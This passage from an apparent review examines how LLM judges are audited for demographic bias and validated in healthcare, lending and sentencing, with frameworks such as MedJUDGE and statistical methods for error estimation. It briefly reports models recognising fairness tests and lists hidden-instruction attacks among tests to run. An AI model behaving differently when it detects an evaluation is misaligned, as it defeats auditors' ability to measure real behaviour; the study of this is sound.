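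There is slightly more evidence on language. In exploratory checks on HealthBench, whose rubrics are in English, Liu and colleagues found that English answers to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish answers. Translating the rubrics into Spanish raised the Spanish answers' average score. This suggests that the judge gave English answers higher scores partly because they matched the rubric's language, although the translated rubrics may also have been easier to satisfy.

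Answers in one language can also score lower because they are worse. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), four of five models reasoned significantly better in English than in French, according to physicians' ratings. A fair test of a judge therefore needs answers of equal quality in both languages.

Some judges are more consistent across languages than others. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) compared three judges' verdicts on general questions in English and 22 other languages. GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time, Jev 93.4% and a Qwen model 85.7%. Jev's agreement was 77.5% in Yoruba and 96.8% in Albanian, so a hospital can't assume that a good average applies to its patients' languages.

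### Models that assess patients

Young and Matthews found little sign of racial or sex bias in their audit of pain treatment. They tested 17 models, some with reasoning both on and off, on six cases of their own. Most of the models also assessed 50 cases written by a clinician. Each case appeared with eight patient identities (four races for each of two sexes), which the prompt either stated or suggested through a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid.

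None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician-written cases, no average pain rating differed by more than 0.17 points. A less strict correction left six significant differences, all higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. Changing the identity typically changed an answer only about half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt. Answers varied far more across models and their settings, with the same White man receiving the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

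The results for opioids are less certain than those for pain ratings, because some differences of around 10 percentage points remained possible. Many models also offered the White man an opioid almost every time, so the cases may have been too clear to reveal a bias that affects only borderline decisions.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of emergency patients on a five-level scale. They changed the patient's gender and first name in 9,346 cases based on real visits to a Boston hospital. The two versions of a case received different ratings in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

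Like the invented judge above, Nemotron flipped often and almost equally in both directions. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped less often but rated the woman less urgent than the man 2.15 times as often as the reverse. For Gemini-3-Flash the ratio was 1.34. Random variation explains little of Gemini's 11.7% flip rate, since its noise floor was 0.4%.

Hiding the patient's name, age and gender cut Gemini's flip rate to 0.5% and reduced its agreement with human triage by only 2.3% in relative terms. The drop in flips is expected, because removing the name and gender makes the two versions nearly identical. It doesn't show that the model would treat real men and women equally, since their records differ in other ways. Asking the five models to reason step by step reduced agreement with human triage in all of them and increased flips in four.

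### Models that assess borrowers

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 8,373 US mortgage applications that lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Each model received every application twice, once as filed and once with the minority share and relative income of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area, closely matched on income. The applicant's finances stayed the same, and the prompt never stated the applicant's race.

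The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications as filed but 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was changed to a White one. Mistral-7B denied applications at nearly the same rate after the change but gave different reasons. Among the New York applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods that it denied both times, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% as filed and 7.7% after the change. An applicant can't correct or dispute "other", and US rules require lenders to give specific reasons.

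The researchers also tried adding fairness instructions. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model denied the minority-neighbourhood version, averaged over states and groups.

| Model | No fairness instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
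| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

A general instruction to be fair and obey the law widened Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. With this instruction, the models also used the vague reason "other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 35 of 60 combinations of model, state and group, up from 20. Agarwal and colleagues did not test the simplest remedy, leaving the neighbourhood's minority share out of the prompt.

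All four models are small. The prompts lacked credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The prompts also used a chat format the models weren't trained on, so the fairness instructions might work better in normal use.

Much larger models from 2026 did better in a test that varied names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, assess job applications, credit applications and descriptions of emergency patients. The models rated each case, made a yes-or-no decision and ranked the case against others. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White and other names showed a significant difference after correction. Being listed first affected a candidate's rank about as much as any demographic difference did, or more.

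The newer models may be fairer, or a name may be a weaker cue than a stated minority percentage. The test also had only 12 basic profiles per field, and in lending it could have missed small penalties in the rankings.

### Models that sentence defendants

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) had 16 models decide sentences in Chinese criminal cases. They created 177,100 versions of 1,100 real judgments by changing one of 65 attributes at a time. The attributes included the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online.

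With randomness set to its minimum, changing an attribute altered the outcome in more than 15% of cases on average. That figure includes any changes that would have occurred on a rerun, so the researchers also tested for consistent shifts towards longer or shorter sentences. They ran 96 of these tests per model. At a 5% significance threshold, about five should be positive by chance, but 14 of 15 models had significantly more.

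Where the defendant's sex affected the models' sentences, women generally received shorter ones. Defendants with rural household registration tended to receive longer ones. Earlier research had found both patterns in human decisions. Models whose sentences were closer to the courts' also showed more bias, which suggests that they had learned the courts' biases along with their sentencing habits. Even so, the models' sentences differed from the courts' by more than five years on average.

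Increasing the models' randomness reduced the number of detectable biases but made the sentences less consistent, so it hid the biases more than it removed them. Newer and larger models were no fairer. But most of the models tested were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

### What these audits can miss

A single name represents a group poorly. In the pain study by Young and Matthews, Gemma 3 12B rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's, although both names represented White men. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the audit, an effect specific to his name would have looked like a racial difference. Names also suggest social class, which an audit can't easily separate from race.

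Models may also detect that they are being tested for fairness. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four copies of one application under different names, the models always ranked them equally. Asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness test 89% of the time. They also gave equal ranks when only a hobby differed, so the ties may reflect the fact that the applications were otherwise identical. To avoid this, the researchers varied the quality of the applications and gave each race the same mix of strong and weak ones. The models then mentioned a fairness test without being asked only 2% of the time.

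A model can make fair decisions and still have latent bias, as *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports from tests using 1,500 pairs of mortgage prompts with names associated with Black and White applicants. A different prompt might cause that bias to affect decisions.

Leaving race and income out of a prompt doesn't remove details that stand in for them, such as the neighbourhoods in the mortgage study. Another triage audit, summarised by Young and Matthews, found that models changed patients' priority in harmful ways because of homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use, but not because of race or insurance. A hospital that varied only race in its audit might therefore miss a judge that marks down answers about homeless patients.

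A judge's verdict should sometimes change when the description of the person changes. An answer that recommends a drug unsafe in pregnancy should score lower if the patient is pregnant, and a borrower's income affects whether they can repay a loan. Hu and colleagues left out cases where the law makes an attribute relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. The triage audit excluded obstetric cases for a similar reason. For other attributes, experts have to decide beforehand which changes are justified, or the audit will count good clinical judgment as bias.

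Those experts may be biased too. In a study that Young and Matthews cite, half of the White medical trainees surveyed believed myths about how Black and White bodies differ, and these trainees gave a Black patient lower pain ratings. A judge that reproduced their ratings perfectly would have a kappa of 1 and the same bias. Combining the ratings of different groups doesn't necessarily help. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that a judge that matches the combined verdict may disagree with every group. If half the raters give an answer a 2 and the other half give it a 4, a judge that gives it a 3 matches the average but none of the raters.

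Checking a model against outcomes instead of expert ratings can still miss bias. When Young and Matthews compared DeepSeek-V3.1's triage ratings with hospital admissions, the ratings were about equally well calibrated for men and women. Yet the model rated the female version of a case less urgent than the male version about twice as often as the reverse. Admission is also a clinician's decision, so it may carry some of the same bias.

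## What published studies test, and the frameworks proposed for regulated fields

Most medical studies that use a language-model judge don't report testing it for bias. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 such studies and found no bias test in 36. Three studies tested for position bias, two for self-preference and one for length bias. None of the 49 tested whether the judge could tell a trivial error from a life-threatening one.

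None of the studies tested whether a judge's verdicts stay stable over time. Companies can update their models without telling users, so a judge that a hospital validated in March may score differently in June. Only about 20% of the studies reported the judge's version, so later researchers usually couldn't check for such a change.

Li and colleagues counted 13 studies as having no human validators, but seven of these did not report a number. The other 36 (not the same 36 that skipped bias tests) used a median of three experts. The larger counts can overstate how many experts checked the judge. MedHELM is counted as a study with 49 clinicians, but only 20 clinicians rated the answers used to test the jury.

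The review lists only MedHELM as assessing demographic fairness, but MedHELM didn't test its own jury for demographic bias, as described earlier. Elsewhere, the review counts either three such studies or none, depending on what qualifies as an assessment.

Only one of the 49 systems had reached production, and it was a genetics knowledge base, not a tool for treating patients. Four others were prototypes or demonstrations. Actual use is probably wider, because companies already sell judges that check clinical documentation and requests for insurers to approve treatment. Li and colleagues say these companies rarely disclose how they tested their products.

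### Why a larger review is more encouraging

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, the review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong alignment between judges and experts in many settings. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' count of how many researchers ran each kind of test, because the alignment figures come only from researchers who compared a judge with experts and published the result.

| Measure | Studies | Median | Range |
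|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.83 | 0.66 to 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.69 | 0.40 to 0.94 |

The figures in this table cover at most 36 of the 134 studies, and fewer if any study appears more than once. Researchers whose judge did badly may also have been less likely to publish.

Two of the underlying results show that a single figure can give an incomplete picture of a judge's reliability. One judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts, but 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts.

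The two reviews also selected their studies differently. For the larger one, the researchers searched titles and abstracts in databases that included a major preprint server, using phrases such as "LLM-as-a-judge" and "GPT as judge". Li and colleagues searched for any language-model term combined with a word such as "evaluation", then narrowed 11,727 records by keyword and reading. They found preprints mainly by following citations, which helped add 16 studies to the 33 from databases. They also accepted studies using a few older kinds of language model that classify text but don't generate it.

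A 2024 paper that described its method as "automated evaluation with GPT-4" could therefore qualify for Li and colleagues' review but not for the larger one. This may be why their review has 12 studies from 2024 and the larger one has seven. The larger review has a much larger number of recent studies, including 46 from January and February 2026. Li and colleagues last searched on 28 January.

Neither review was limited to studies that had checked their judge against people, so both can include unvalidated judges. Neither shows how common such judges are in hospitals.

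### What financial papers leave out

No comparable review covers judges in finance. The closest is *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which examined 164 conference papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025. It looked for five biases that can make a financial system seem better than it is, and found that no single bias was mentioned in more than 28% of the papers.

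These biases concern evaluation generally, and most of them would remain if human experts did all the scoring:

- Look-ahead bias: the system uses information from after the date of the decision. A model tested on trades from 2018 may have read about the markets of 2020 during training.
- Survivorship bias: the test leaves out companies that failed or left the stock exchange.
- Narrative bias: the model gives a coherent explanation that the evidence doesn't support.
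- Objective bias: training has rewarded the model for confident answers over admitting uncertainty.
- Cost bias: the researchers ignore trading fees, the cost of running the model or the delay before it acts.

Of the papers, 26.8% mention look-ahead bias and 1.2% (two papers) mention survivorship bias. These shares don't show how many results are wrong. A paper that mentions look-ahead bias may still suffer from it, and a paper about extracting figures from company filings has no trading costs to report.

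Some of these biases can also affect a judge. A judge that has memorized how a share price moved may give a lucky forecast a high score, and one biased toward tidy stories may accept a story without evidence. Kong and colleagues propose two checks on a model's explanations that a developer could also try on a judge. The first replaces the company's name and checks whether the output still contains facts about the original company. The second supplies scrambled or irrelevant data, which should not produce a detailed explanation or a confident trade.

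These checks are part of a pass-or-fail list with a requirement for each bias. Kong and colleagues say a result that fails any requirement can serve as a proof of concept but can't support a claim that the system is ready for use.

### MedJUDGE

Li and colleagues proposed MedJUDGE to address the gaps they found. It is a framework for deciding what a healthcare organisation should test before it relies on a judge. The organisation first assigns the use to one of three risk tiers. In tier A, the judge's output has no direct effect on patients, as in research or teaching. In tier B, it may affect care indirectly, and a person must verify it before any clinical use. In tier C, it may directly inform decisions about care, such as triage or prescribing.

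The requirements fall under validity (whether the judge assesses what it is supposed to), safety (what happens when it is wrong) and accountability (whether people can audit it).

| Requirement | Tier A | Tier B | Tier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: choice of model | Preferably a different family from the candidate | A different family | A panel from several families |
| Safety: order, format and length tests | Must pass all three | Must pass all three | Must pass all three |
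| Safety: five further bias tests | Where feasible | All those rated critical | All five, with an outside audit |
| Safety: maximum system error | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Safety: resistance to attack | No test | Instructions hidden in the text | Full range of attacks |
| Accountability: experts | A panel at one site | Specialists from several sites | Subspecialists from several institutions, with replication |
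| Accountability: monitoring | Fix the version and log dates | Recalibrate every quarter | Monitor continuously with fixed test cases |
| Accountability: records | Description of the model | Validation evidence | Audit trail and contact with the US Food and Drug Administration |

Validity also includes choosing a judging format that suits the task. Li and colleagues recommend pointwise scoring for structured tasks, such as checking whether a note is complete, and pairwise comparison for more subjective qualities, such as clarity. For complex tasks where errors are dangerous, they recommend splitting the work among several specialised judges.

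The order, format and length tests come first, and a judge that fails any of them should not be used at any tier. For order, the tester presents the same content in different sequences, and the "score variance" must be below 5%. For format, the judge scores the same content on different scales, the tester converts the scores to a common scale, and the same limit applies. For length, the correlation between score and length must be below 0.2 on texts of controlled quality.

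The 5% limit is hard to apply because Li and colleagues don't say exactly what should vary by less than 5%. A judge whose reversals are balanced between the two positions would fail if the tester counted the reversals, but could pass if the tester compared only average scores.

The five further tests are:

- Demographic bias: does the score change when only the patient's race, gender or economic status changes?
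- Severity: does the judge distinguish small errors from dangerous ones, using texts with known errors?
- Self-preference: does the score change when the tester attributes the same text to a different model?
- Stability: does the judge still score correctly after a clinical guideline or the model changes?
- Specialty: does the judge work in each medical field where people will use it?

Li and colleagues rate the severity test "critical" in one part of the paper and "high" in another. The difference matters at tier B, where a missing test blocks deployment only if it is rated critical.

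### How MedJUDGE counts errors

The limits on system error apply to all the judges in a process together. If k judges work in sequence, each is wrong on a share p of texts, and their errors are independent, then:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Li and colleagues give the example of three judges that check a discharge summary for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. If each is wrong 15% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.85³ = 0.39, which is too high even for tier A.

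Three judges can instead vote on the same question. With independent errors, the majority is wrong with probability:

P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.061

The paper gives 0.057, which omits the last term. Judges from the same model family tend to make the same mistakes, so Li and colleagues also calculate the result with an assumed correlation of 0.6:

0.061 + 0.6 × (0.15 − 0.061) ≈ 0.114

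Voting then reduces the error rate from 15% to about 11%, for three times the cost.

Li and colleagues say that correlation also makes a sequence of judges worse, but by their own formula for this case, it lowers the risk from 0.39 to 0.19. The formula has the direction right, because judges that fail on the same summaries affect fewer summaries in total. An organisation that followed the text would reject this process at tier A, while one that used the formula would accept it.

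The limits have a weak basis. The 30% limit comes from HealthBench, where physicians' highest macro F1 with one another was 0.730. Li and colleagues treat this as about 27% disagreement, but macro F1 doesn't measure the share of verdicts on which two people agree. They describe the limits as starting points that need testing on clinical tasks.

### A low-risk and a high-risk use

Suppose a research group wants to know which of two models writes better summaries of clinical trials for a literature review. The judge scores each summary on whether it reports the main result correctly. No patient's care depends on the scores, so this use is in tier A.

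The group chooses pointwise scoring and, if possible, a judge unrelated to either model. It then runs the order, format and length tests. If length and score have a correlation of 0.35 among summaries of similar quality, the group has to change the prompt or the judge before going further, even at this tier.

If the judge passes, people with relevant training at one site score a sample of the summaries. Li and colleagues suggest adding experts until each new one changes the agreement coefficient by less than 0.05. The group reports how well the experts agree with one another, records the judge's version and publishes a short description of the judge's limitations. The group runs the demographic and other bias tests only where feasible.

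Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft warnings about dangerous drug combinations and a judge to decide which ones a physician sees. If the judge suppresses a correct warning, the physician may prescribe the drugs, so this use of a judge is tier C.

The hospital might follow the advice to split up complex tasks by having one judge check which drugs the patient takes, another check the interaction against a current reference, and a third assess how dangerous it is. But each extra judge can introduce errors. To keep the error rate of the whole process below 5%, each of the three could be wrong on at most 1.7% of warnings if their errors were independent. Almost no result in the studies of clinicians, lawyers and financial experts described earlier meets that limit. It may also be impossible to show that a judge meets it where physicians themselves disagree about whether a warning is necessary.

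The hospital would also have to run all five further bias tests. It could plant errors ranging from a misspelt drug name to a fatal dose, and change the patient's sex or race in otherwise identical records. An outside auditor would review these tests, and subspecialists at several institutions would check the judge's verdicts. After launch, the hospital would regularly rerun a fixed set of cases and investigate if performance moved more than 5% from its starting level. A formal review would follow if clinicians overrode more than 15% of the verdicts.

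*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* suggests running the judge in silent mode before launch. The judge processes real cases, but clinicians don't see its verdicts and nobody acts on them. The hospital can then see which warnings the judge would have suppressed, without exposing patients to its mistakes.

MedJUDGE also covers parts of a system that people may not think of as judges, such as a safety filter that blocks some answers or a program that decides which documents a model reads. These can suppress important information. Li and colleagues argue that any component that scores, filters or ranks clinical content needs the same scrutiny, and they found no study that audited one. They acknowledge that MedJUDGE doesn't fully deal with omissions, such as a drug allergy left out of a fluent discharge summary.

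### Judge scores as one kind of evidence in finance

In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (July 2026), Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues at Prometeia, a financial consulting and technology firm, argue that a bank should validate the whole application, including its data, design, performance, governance and computer systems. They give the judge a smaller role, using its score as a diagnostic to help locate problems, alongside fixed rules and expert review.

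For example, a bank may use a model to draft a memo about a loan application. Ordinary software can check whether the totals add up, and a separate test can check whether the system retrieved the right accounts. A language-model judge can assess whether the memo explains the main risks, and a credit expert can review the cases where judges disagree. If the judge gives a low score for completeness, the bank can check whether the missing risk was in the retrieved documents.

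Payzun and colleagues also want validators to examine the steps behind an answer. A loan memo can reach a sensible conclusion even though the system read another customer's file or skipped a required approval, and a judge given only the final memo would miss either error.

They recommend explicit rubrics, fixed model versions, several different judges and comparison with texts that people have scored. They also advise against reporting only averages, which can hide rare but serious failures. The bank would use this evidence to decide whether to approve the system, approve it with conditions or reject it. An internal search assistant would need less evidence than a system that helps to assess creditworthiness.

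### Monitoring replies as they are written

Validation before launch can't cover every question users will ask. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) proposes checking compliance continuously with GOVLLM, an open-source program that has judges score a system's replies while people use it. The criteria include data privacy, transparency and human oversight.

The overall score is a weighted average of the scores on each criterion. Each criterion also has a minimum score, so excellent transparency can't make up for poor privacy. If the judges' overall scores for a reply differ by more than a set amount, the program sends the reply to a person. Most juries average the scores or take a majority vote, but Dussert treats such disagreements as a sign that the rules may be unclear. The financial study by Luan and colleagues gives this idea some support, since human analysts were often split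 where the judges were.

However, disagreement can't reveal an error that all the judges share. It can also appear only in GOVLLM's testing module, where every judge scores every criterion. In live use, each criterion, such as privacy, goes to one specialised judge. Dussert leaves testing of the disagreement signal to future work.

Dussert tested the judges themselves on 49 cases, each with four yes-or-no questions whose answers were known. The four judges were models small enough to run on a laptop, so private data need not leave the organisation. They gave the expected answer to between 51.5% and 69.1% of the questions, while random guessing would get 50%. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Larger models might do much better.

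Some judges also wrote an explanation that correctly identified a violation, then marked the reply as compliant. Software can look for such contradictions without being given the correct verdict, so this check is easy to run in live use.

### MERCI Cards

*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) presents a framework called Model-Evaluation-Rubric-Iterate, which focuses on keeping a record of decisions. Komarla and Szymanski applied it to AI systems for work under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence affected by racial bias. Komarla founded Redo.io, a nonprofit that builds technology for resentencing in California.

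Each time the team revises the system, it issues a new card listing the model, prompt, supporting documents, rubric and weights. The judge should come from a different model family and use at least as much reasoning as the model it evaluates. The team can break either rule but must record doing so.

The card shows the judge's and the human reviewers' average scores on each criterion, and the gap between them. Here is an invented example for a system that searches trial transcripts:

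| Criterion | Judge | Human reviewers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the transcript accurately | 0.95 | 0.93 | +0.02 |
| Finds every passage that may show bias | 0.85 | 0.60 | +0.25 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.765 | +0.135 |

Suppose the team requires an average of at least 0.75 and at least 0.70 on each criterion, from both the judge and the reviewers. Both averages pass, but the release fails because the reviewers scored one criterion at 0.60. The gaps suggest that the team can rely on the judge to check quotations but should keep people searching for missed passages.

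A small gap between averages can be misleading, though, because large errors in both directions can cancel out. This happened with the judge's scores for human-written solutions in the German exam study by Nagl and colleagues. A card would show almost no gap, and the team might delegate a task that the judge does poorly. Reporting the average size of the errors on individual texts would reveal the problem.

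Komarla and Szymanski also let a team leave out human scores when the reviewers disagree too much. The judge's score might then be the only one on the criteria that experts find hardest. They warn, however, that disagreement may mean the question is genuinely contested, in which case reporting the range of opinions may be better than rewriting the rubric.

### Whether the frameworks catch faulty judges

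There is little evidence that any of these frameworks stops people from relying on a bad judge in practice. Li and colleagues call MedJUDGE a conceptual framework and describe its requirements as hypotheses. Payzun and colleagues draw on their experience of validating systems for financial institutions but report no test results.

Kong and colleagues say a survey validates their checklist. Of the 50 researchers and practitioners who completed all the required questions, 74% said ready-made evaluation tools were scarce or didn't exist. This shows demand for a checklist, but not that the checklist finds faulty evaluations.

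The clearest result comes from Dussert's 49 cases, on which one judge did barely better than guessing. But this was a laboratory test, and experts still need to validate the cases. Whether the best judge met the program's 70% standard for reliability also depended on the order of the questions. It scored 69.1% with the original order and 71.7% with the order reversed.

Komarla and Szymanski report that their cards can help developers find weak areas and improve a system from one version to the next. This evidence is closer to practice because it comes from real deployments, but it concerns improving the system that the judge evaluates, not detecting the judge's own errors.

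MedJUDGE's error limit alone would favour the more dangerous of the two judges compared earlier on 1,000 segments of patient letters, which shows why a framework needs testing. The lax judge missed most of the serious errors but was wrong on just 9.6% of all segments, within the 10% limit for tier B. The sensitive judge caught most of the serious errors but was wrong on 31% of segments, so it would fail even tier A. The severity test should expose the lax judge, provided the hospital treats it as compulsory.

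A better trial would have testers apply a framework to sound and faulty judges without knowing which were which. The researchers could then count how many faulty judges passed and how many sound ones failed.

### When strict requirements leave texts unread

Strict requirements can also do harm if the alternative to an imperfect judge is no review. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 AI-written letters a month, 20 of them contain a serious error, and staff have time to read 100. If staff choose letters at random, they will find about two of the faulty ones. A judge that flags 100 letters, including half of the faulty ones, would lead them to ten.

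Nobody checks the other 900 letters, so the clinic doesn't meet tier B's condition that a person verify the output. If it had to satisfy tier C first, about eight more faulty letters would reach patients every month until it did. Small clinics and nonprofits would probably wait longest, because they can least afford panels of specialists.

Scaling requirements with risk, as MedJUDGE and the Prometeia proposal do, works well for research and teaching. It helps less with high-risk uses, where the requirements are heaviest and errors in output that nobody reads are also the most dangerous.

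The evidence needed to justify using a judge also depends on what it replaces. In the clinic, staff read 100 letters either way, so even a mediocre judge is an improvement as long as nobody assumes that the other 900 are safe. If staff had previously read all 1,000 letters and caught 18 of the 20 errors, using the same judge to cut their reading to 100 would let ten errors through instead of two. This second use would need much stronger evidence than the first.

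Kong and colleagues answer a similar objection about financial research, that strict standards may discourage early work and exclude groups that can't afford the necessary data. They say researchers who lack the data should make a narrower claim. The clinic could do the same by telling its staff that the judge only suggests which letters to read first.

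## How to validate a judge for one use

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to write letters explaining test results and medication to patients. Clinicians read every letter before it goes out. The hospital wants a judge to screen the letters, so that clinicians read only the ones it flags and the rest go straight to patients. The hospital and its figures are invented, but the methods come from published work.

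### What to decide before testing

The hospital first has to decide what happens after each verdict. Here, flagged letters go to a clinician and the rest go to the patient, so missing an error is worse than wrongly flagging a correct letter.

Next, the hospital has to define a harmful error. The definition might include any statement that could lead a patient to take a wrong dose or ignore a dangerous symptom, but exclude a misspelt clinic name. Two clinicians label each test letter as faulty or faultless without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settles disagreements. The statistics below assume that the settled label is correct, an assumption that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) state in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If the clinicians often disagree about what is harmful, the hospital should improve the definition before testing any judge.

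The hospital then sets two limits before seeing the results, because afterwards it might be tempted to accept whatever the judge achieved. The judge must catch at least 85% of faulty letters, and it may flag at most a quarter of all letters, because clinicians have no time to read more. If the judge returns a risk score, the hospital should also choose a cutoff for flagging, using different letters from those in the final test.

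Suppose the judge has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and 5% of letters are faulty. For 10,000 letters:

| | Faulty | Faultless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 450 | 1,900 | 2,350 |
| Judge passes | 50 | 7,600 | 7,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 23.5% of letters, and about 19% of those flagged are faulty. It meets both limits but misses 50 faulty letters. It would fail MedJUDGE's 5% error limit for high-risk uses because it is wrong on 19.5% of letters, and nearly all of those errors are false alarms.

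Clinicians also miss errors. If they catch 90% of the errors in the letters they read, 50 faulty letters would reach patients when clinicians read every letter, and 95 would when the hospital uses the judge. Clinicians would read 7,650 fewer letters, and 45 more faulty ones would reach patients.

### Estimating the error rate from the flags

The hospital may also want to know whether the letters are getting better from month to month. The flagged share is a poor guide, because it mixes real errors with false alarms:

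Flagged share = recall × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

= 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.235

Solving for the error rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and that Lee and colleagues apply to judges:

Error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

= (0.235 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.70 = 5%

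The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags faulty and faultless letters equally often. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the measured recall or specificity. The result describes the whole batch but doesn't show which letters are faulty.

The correction still works if the share of faulty letters changes, as long as recall and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where correct answers made up half of the test data but from 25% to 75% of the labelled data. In a similar experiment, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found an average bias below 0.007 for the correction and up to 0.14 for its own proposed method.

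It fails if recall or specificity shifts after validation. In every row of this table, the true error rate is still 5% and the hospital still uses the values from validation in the formula.

| Change after validation | Flagged share | "Corrected" error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 5.0% |
| Specificity falls to 0.75 | 28.3% | 11.8% |
| Specificity rises to 0.85 | 18.8% | −1.8% |
| Recall falls to 0.60 | 22.0% | 2.9% |

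When the rate comes out negative, the hospital can at least see that something is wrong. The fall in recall is more dangerous, because the judge now misses 200 faulty letters instead of 50 while the reported error rate improves.

Such shifts can occur when a different model writes the texts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions from a public benchmark. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. But when Mistral Large judged the answers and the correction used one set of error rates for both models, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. A hospital that changes its letter-writing model therefore can't assume that the judge's old recall and specificity still apply.

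### How many letters experts must label

Recall depends only on the faulty letters, so their number determines how precisely the hospital can estimate it. For an expected recall r and a margin d, the usual 95% formula is:

Faulty letters needed = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

= 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 139

If 5% of letters contain errors, clinicians would have to label about 2,780 randomly drawn letters to find 139 with errors. At five minutes a letter, this would take each of the two clinicians about 230 hours. The sample would also contain about 2,640 letters without errors, enough to estimate specificity to within 1.5 percentage points.

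Even 139 errors may be too few for a decision. Suppose the hospital requires the whole 95% interval for recall to be above its limit of 0.85. A judge whose true recall is 0.90 would then pass only about half the time, because about half of its estimates would fall below 0.90. To give that judge an 80% chance of passing, the hospital would need roughly 280 errors, which it could expect to find in about 5,600 random letters.

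### Looking where errors are likely

Targeted sampling reduces the number of labels needed by drawing more letters from groups where errors are common. Labeling mostly flagged letters gives little information about recall, because the missed errors are all among the letters the judge passed. Even the best split between flagged and passed letters would need about 2,600 labels, only slightly fewer than random sampling would.

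A second way to find suspicious letters helps more. This could be another judge, or a simple program that picks out letters mentioning a changed dose. In this example, a second judge flags 800 of the 7,650 letters that the first one passed.

| Group | Letters | Labelled | Faulty letters found | Each counts as | Estimated faulty letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first judge | 2,350 | 235 | 45 | 10 | 450 |
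| Passed by the first, flagged by the second | 800 | 400 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Passed by both | 6,850 | 685 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The raw labels give a recall of 45/66 = 0.68, which is too low because missed errors are over-represented in the clinicians' sample. Reweighting corrects this by counting each letter in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a letter from a group in which clinicians labelled one in ten counts as ten. This gives an estimate of 450/500 = 0.90, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, from only 1,320 labels.

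That margin is fragile, since the one faulty letter in the last group counts as ten in the estimate. If clinicians had found none there, the estimate would be 0.92, and if they had found three, it would be 0.87. Clinicians still have to check that group, because otherwise they would never find errors that both judges miss.

The best mix of faulty and faultless letters to label depends on what the hospital wants to estimate. For the corrected error rate, the judge's specificity matters more than its recall because nearly all the letters are faultless. Lee and colleagues give a quick rule for choosing the mix, but it assumes a nearly perfect judge. For this judge, the rule gives about five faultless letters per faulty one, while their full variance formula gives about 25.

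In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) instead draw 20 random subsets of the texts and calculate how well the judge agrees with other language models on each. Experts then label the subset where this agreement is closest to that on the full collection. Compared with random selection, this reduced the error in estimated agreement with people by 18.7% on average and the number of labels needed by 32.5%. On one medical dataset it saved an estimated $1,041.67 in expert time. However, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. The method was also built for correlations and similar coefficients, so it doesn't solve the hospital's problem of finding rare errors.

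### Combining expert labels with judge labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a few expert labels to adjust a large number of judge labels. Let e be the share of labelled letters that experts find faulty, f the share of those same letters that the judge flags, and F the share it flags among the unlabelled letters. The estimated error rate is:

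Plain version: e + (F − f)

Tuned version (PPI++): e + λ(F − f)

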